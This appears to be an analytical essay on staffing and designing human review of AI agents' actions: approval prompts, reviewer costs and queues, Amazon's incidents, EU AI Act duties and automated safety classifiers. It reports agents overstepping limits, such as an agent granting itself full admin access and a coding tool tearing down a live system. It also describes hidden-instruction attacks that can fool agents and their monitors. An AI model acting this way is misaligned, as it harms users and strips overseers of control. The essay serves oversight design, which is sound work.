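People who receive advice usually form an answer of their own, whereas someone at an approval prompt starts from a finished proposal and only has to let it through. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* is closer to the approval prompt, because cardiologists reviewed a completed first assessment of how well a heart was pumping. They finished sooner and made substantial changes less often when an AI had produced the assessment than when a sonographer, the technician who takes the images, had. Their final assessments were also closer to earlier clinical ones with the AI, so its drafts were probably better, and the cardiologists were not simply being careless. The trial did not compare junior with senior cardiologists.

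The radiologists' resistance to wrong advice should carry over best when the prompt shows the evidence. A radiologist who doubts the AI can look at the whole image, and an engineer can do something similar if the prompt displays the full command and the files it affects. But if a script's contents are hidden, or the user's restriction is missing from the screen, even an experienced engineer has little basis for judging the action.

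Wrongly rejecting proposals is a bigger problem with agents because harmful actions are presumably much rarer than wrong labels were in the tutoring study. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful and reviewers refuse them at the rates in that study. Tutors would stop 1.7 harmful actions and block 205 harmless ones, while the other reviewers would stop 1.2 and block 133. The tutors would therefore make about 150 more needless refusals for each additional harmful action they stopped. Users would hardly tolerate blocking so much legitimate work, and they currently refuse only about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. An expert reviewer with the tutors' habits would probably have to become more trusting, and might then catch no more harmful actions than anyone else.

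Refusing an action also differs from rejecting advice. A cardiologist who rejects an AI's suggestion still has to give a diagnosis, which may be right, but a payment that a reviewer refuses stays unpaid until somebody pays it another way or the agent tries again. A needless refusal may only cause a delay, but an urgent payment or security fix may not be able to wait.

Approval prompts could show confidence scores like those in the accounting software, and experienced reviewers might use them better. But the scores would have to reflect whether the user wants the action, not only whether the agent has predicted its effect correctly. Bookkeeping software gives a low score when a payment could belong in several categories. An agent can give a high score to a command because it will almost certainly delete a folder, even if the user doesn't want the folder deleted. If an attacker's hidden instructions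 have misled the agent, its scores could be high for the actions that most need checking. Experts who have learned to check less when scores are high would then be easier to fool than people who ignore the scores.

Mistakes in the books are also easier to fix than many other mistakes agents make. An accountant who finds the gift cards under staff meals in January can usually move them with a correcting entry. So a firm can reasonably let juniors accept doubtful categories and have a senior check them at the end of the month. This would fail for payments to outsiders, because the money could be gone by then.

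## Which reviewers deployments can staff

Before an agent pays a supplier, someone has to answer the approval prompt. That person may be the user who set the task, a colleague on the same team or a specialist whose job is to handle such requests. Each lacks some of the four kinds of knowledge that help a reviewer, and specialists are also expensive.

### The user alone

Consumer agents rely on their users as reviewers. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work in the background and can use more than 4,000 apps. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, they have built-in rules for when to act and when to ask for approval, and users can add their own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. It prepared an invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

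The tester was the right person to say whether the article was unpaid. But a user working alone often has neither the accounting knowledge to tell whether an invoice charges the right tax nor the security knowledge to suspect that the billing address came from a forged email.

Since November, some US subscribers have also been able to let a Dot pay for things. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must confirm every purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The check records who approved the purchase, which may help in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the person read the order or that the shop is genuine.

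Users may soon face fewer of these requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that when OpenAI opened Dots to cheaper subscriptions in December, it also said they had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. Both changes have users give more general permission earlier instead of judging each action. In Yan's experiment, lay users who set rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than those who judged each one.

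Employers have more control. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that changing data requires human approval by default, though the agent's builder can alter this. In company accounts, workspace policy may determine which prompts employees see, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The company can then decide when an agent must ask for approval, but the person answering may still be an employee with no training in the field.

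### A colleague on the same team

A colleague knows the field and the company's systems. Amazon began using colleagues as reviewers after an incident in December 2025. In March 2026, the press reported stricter rules, some of which Amazon denies.

According to Quinn (2026), *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system in the December incident. This took Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, offline in mainland China. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

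*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this new requirement, both to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*) and in its own statement.

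Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its reviews. CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset".

| Reported measure | What it required, and of whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review, after the December incident | A peer reviews production access | Amazon confirms it |
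| Senior sign-off, March 2026 | Senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | The Financial Times reported it; Amazon denies it |
| 90-day reset, after the retail outages | Engineers working on 335 critical systems get two reviews and document their changes | Business Insider reported it from internal documents |

The reset and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if the two-review rule applied to all changes, AI-assisted or not. The claim about senior engineers remains disputed, although Jost and colleagues repeat a version of it as fact in their introduction.

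None of these accounts reports how many faulty changes the reviewers caught, how long the reviews took or whether outages became rarer. Even if outages did become rarer, it would be hard to tell whether the reviewers were the reason, because Amazon also made other changes, such as updating its internal guidance.

It is also unclear whether a senior engineer would have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI. An engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague might have known that the wiki was outdated, but this would have helped only if the review showed where the advice came from. A colleague who sees only the proposed change doesn't know the agent's earlier steps or the user's exact request, and may know no more than the user about how agents fail. Amazon also said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact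 than it should have. Limiting how much a single change can affect might therefore help as much as adding a reviewer.

Quinn objects that peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. But the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, and the reports don't include how many of the people laid off could have reviewed code. The remaining employees may also have less time to concentrate. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak, in which time on email and chat more than doubled after people adopted AI tools, while time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%.

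### A dedicated specialist queue

Specialists can also review agents' actions for many users at once. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes how to build a queue for these reviews. The agent pauses, and the system stores the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. A reviewer then decides in a separate approval app. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system blocks the action. The document is advice to customers and includes no figures on how well such queues work.

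Some accounting firms had both users and experts reviewing AI's work before 2026. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* describes how RSM uses AI to write papers on tax positions. The user, the user's supervisors and tax experts review each paper, and the experts may reject something the others found plausible.

Botkeeper, which sells bookkeeping software, hired a team to review every recommendation its AI made. It later limited their reviews to transactions with a confidence score below 99%, and eventually stopped the reviews altogether. Its chief executive, Enrico Palmerino, said the software had become accurate enough. He also thought customers were poor reviewers, because they would rather ignore a question than spend five to 15 minutes on a correction. The article gives no error rates for any of these stages, so readers cannot tell what the company lost by removing the reviewers.

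Specialists who review actions from a queue mostly don't know what the user intended. Including the agent's reasoning in the record doesn't solve this if the agent misunderstood the request, so the record should also include the user's own words.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements for overseers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Many agents that edit code or file invoices fall outside that category.

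Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

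Neither article requires a particular degree or a minimum catch rate, so a trained loan clerk could qualify to oversee a credit-scoring system. A senior engineer with no power to stop the system would not qualify. An employer who punishes staff for slowing the queue arguably takes away the authority that Article 26 requires.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date that applies to a company's system is in the amended Act.

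### The supply and cost of specialists

There are fewer security specialists than accountants, and they are better paid. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of information security analysts at about $125,000 a year in May 2024, compared with about $82,000 for accountants and auditors. It counted about 183,000 jobs for security analysts and 1.58 million for accountants and auditors. It expected security jobs to grow by 29% over ten years and accounting jobs by 5%.

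These figures do not show how many people are looking for work, or how many would want to spend their days answering approval prompts. Jost and colleagues describe a persistent shortage of developers with security skills but give no figure for it. Their sample gives some idea of who is available. They recruited 159 developers for their Python skills, and of these, four had a certificate in IT security and three had a degree in it. A company that picks reviewers from its ordinary developers should expect few to have formal security training.

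### How many reviewers a company needs

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, and 2% of those actions need a person's approval. Reviewers then receive

200 × 30 × 0.02 = 120 cases an hour

One reviewer working without breaks can handle 120 cases an hour at 30 seconds each. At five minutes each, the same cases take 600 minutes of work, which requires ten experts working without breaks. If experts spend 80% of their time on cases, the company needs 12.5 of them. An automatic screen that forwards only a fifth of the cases reduces this to 2.5.

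Suppose also that quick reviewers catch 45% of the harmful cases, as people with the conventional prompt did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Suppose that experts catch 70%, and that the screen forwards 80% of the harmful cases.

| Arrangement | Cases an hour for people | Time per case | Reviewers at 80% utilisation | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of everything | 120 | 30 s | 1.25 | 45% |
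| Expert review of everything | 120 | 5 min | 12.5 | 70% |
| Screen, then experts | 24 | 5 min | 2.5 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% |

The screen reduces the number of experts needed by ten but lets through another 14% of the harmful cases. If 1% of the 120 cases are harmful, having experts review everything stops about 0.17 more harmful actions an hour than the chain does. Ten security analysts on median pay cost about $600 an hour in wages, so each extra harmful action they stop costs about $3,600. That would be worth paying to protect a production database, but not to prevent a misfiled expense.

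Multiplying 80% by 70% assumes that experts do equally well on the harmful cases the screen forwards and the ones it misses. The chain would catch 70% of harmful cases if the screen missed only those that experts would also miss, and 50% if it missed only those that experts would catch. Screening would also raise the share of harmful cases in the experts' queue from 1% to 4%. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was common, so experts might do better on a screened queue.

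Reviewers also can't catch harmful actions that never reach their queue. If the rule that selects the 2% for review includes only nine in ten harmful actions, selection and review together catch about 50% of all harmful actions.

The spare 20% of reviewers' time prevents long waits. Cases arrive unevenly, and ten experts who are always busy could never clear a backlog. The Erlang C queueing formula estimates the average wait when cases arrive at random and vary in length. It gives about 3.4 minutes with 11 experts and about half a minute with 13. Three experts handling the screened cases would each have more free time than the 13, but the average wait would still be about 2.2 minutes, because a small team is more likely to have everyone busy at once.

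If the agents run day and night, filling one post takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Keeping the 12.5 experts on duty would take about 52 employees and cost roughly $6.6 million a year at the median pay for security analysts. With the screen, the company would need 10 or 11 people and pay about $1.3 million a year.

### Asking each person what they know

A company can get more from the same reviewers by asking the user about intent and a specialist about consequences. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone at the company asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The requester knew that read-only access was enough, but might not have recognised what the role allowed. A cloud engineer would have recognised this, but might have assumed that the requester needed it. Anthropic's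 automated check flagged the mismatch. The two people could also have caught it if the engineer had explained what the role permits and the requester had then said whether they wanted that.

No experiment described so far has tested this arrangement, but an invented example shows how it might help. Suppose that half of the harmful cases go against the user's wishes and half have harmful technical effects. The user catches 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second, while the specialist catches 20% of the first and 60% of the second. Either person reviewing everything alone would catch 40%. If each case goes to the person more likely to catch it, they catch 60% between them without reviewing any case twice.

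The gain depends on sending each case to the right reviewer. If a quarter of the cases go to the wrong one, the catch rate falls to 50%. Cases like the billing request need both reviewers, because neither knows enough to see the problem alone.

### Automatic screening first

AWS advises sorting actions by risk, so that agents can read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, perhaps from several people. AWS also recommends that fixed rules make the final decision on an action's risk. A language model that reads the same material as the agent could be manipulated by the same hidden instructions and rate a dangerous action as harmless.

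Anthropic's auto mode relies more on a classifier that judges each action in context. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack it with synthetic examples. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

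Another outside test had a better result but reveals less about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks, ten times each, on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without the extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models.

These tests did not compare the classifier with fixed rules. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, and they can easily require approval for every message to an outsider. But it would be hard to write a rule that detects invoice rows in a file called report.csv when the user allowed only totals. A company could use rules to choose which actions need review and a classifier to check those actions for problems.

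A deployment that screens actions also needs a reviewer for the difficult cases. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. The hardest cases can therefore end up with the user, who may know less than a specialist about the consequences.

### A second independent reviewer

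If two reviewers each catch 70% of harmful actions, and either can refuse, together they catch

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

This is true only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Using a second reviewer also doubles the reviewing time and nearly doubles the number of false alarms. If each reviewer refuses 5% of harmless actions, the pair refuses 9.75%.

Reviewers who work in sequence may not be independent. At RSM, a senior reviews recommendations that the user has already accepted, and then a manager, a director or even a partner reviews them. Someone who knows that two colleagues have approved the work may check it less carefully. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the catch rate stays at 70%.

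The AI Act requires independent reviewers in one area, the use of remote biometric systems such as face recognition in a crowd. When such a system identifies someone, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

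A weak second reviewer may add almost nothing. For example, Anthropic's testers would have added only six refusals to those of the automated check. A second reviewer is more useful if they know something the first does not, which is a reason to pair a user with a specialist instead of pairing two engineers.

### Sampling afterwards

A company can also let quick reviewers decide and have an expert examine some of their decisions later. In the illustrative company, a 5% sample of an eight-hour day's cases is 48 cases, which takes one expert four hours at five minutes each. If three harmful actions get past the quick reviewers each day and the expert recognises 70% of those in the sample, the expert will find about one every ten working days.

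Sampling therefore catches very little harm directly. It is more useful for measuring how well reviewers do and telling them about mistakes, which they rarely hear about otherwise. AWS recommends recording who decided, when and why, and checking these records for signs of fatigue. For example, a reviewer who approves 200 payments in a row, each within two seconds, has probably stopped reading. According to Accounting Today, a council at the accounting firm KPMG reviews information daily about employees' use of generative AI to look for improper use, but the article doesn't report what the council has found.

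Experts can also choose which cases to sample. Checking every approved deletion and 1% of the routine changes would probably find more harm than checking 5% of everything. Irreversible actions still need a good reviewer beforehand.

### When delay leads people to switch review off

Expert review doesn't protect users who avoid it because it takes five minutes. AWS lists approval systems without time limits as a common mistake, because an agent can wait indefinitely if the reviewer is away. It recommends typically blocking the action once the time runs out. Blocking is safe for most deletions but could do harm if the action is an urgent security fix.

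Users already remove prompts that take only seconds to answer. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

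These figures don't show that delay was the reason. Some users may want an agent to work overnight, and others may run it in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. This suggests that the number of interruptions matters as well as their length.

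Using experts can lose its benefit if people avoid expert review. In the illustrative company, experts who review everything catch 70% of harmful cases, while quick reviewers catch 45%. If people avoid the expert queue in more than about 36% of harmful cases but never avoid quick review, the quick reviewers stop more harm. The screened queue catches 56%, so it loses its advantage once people avoid it in about 20% of harmful cases. However, people would have less reason to avoid it because most cases never reach an expert.

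Administrators can prevent some of this by fixing the permission mode for everyone, but employees under pressure may then run the command themselves or turn to a tool the company doesn't control. It is better to make the wait less disruptive. AWS describes a setup in which an agent acknowledges a request at once and the approval continues in the background, so the user can come back later. An agent can prepare the rest of the month's invoices while one payment waits for an accountant, but a database migration has to stop until an engineer approves the next step.
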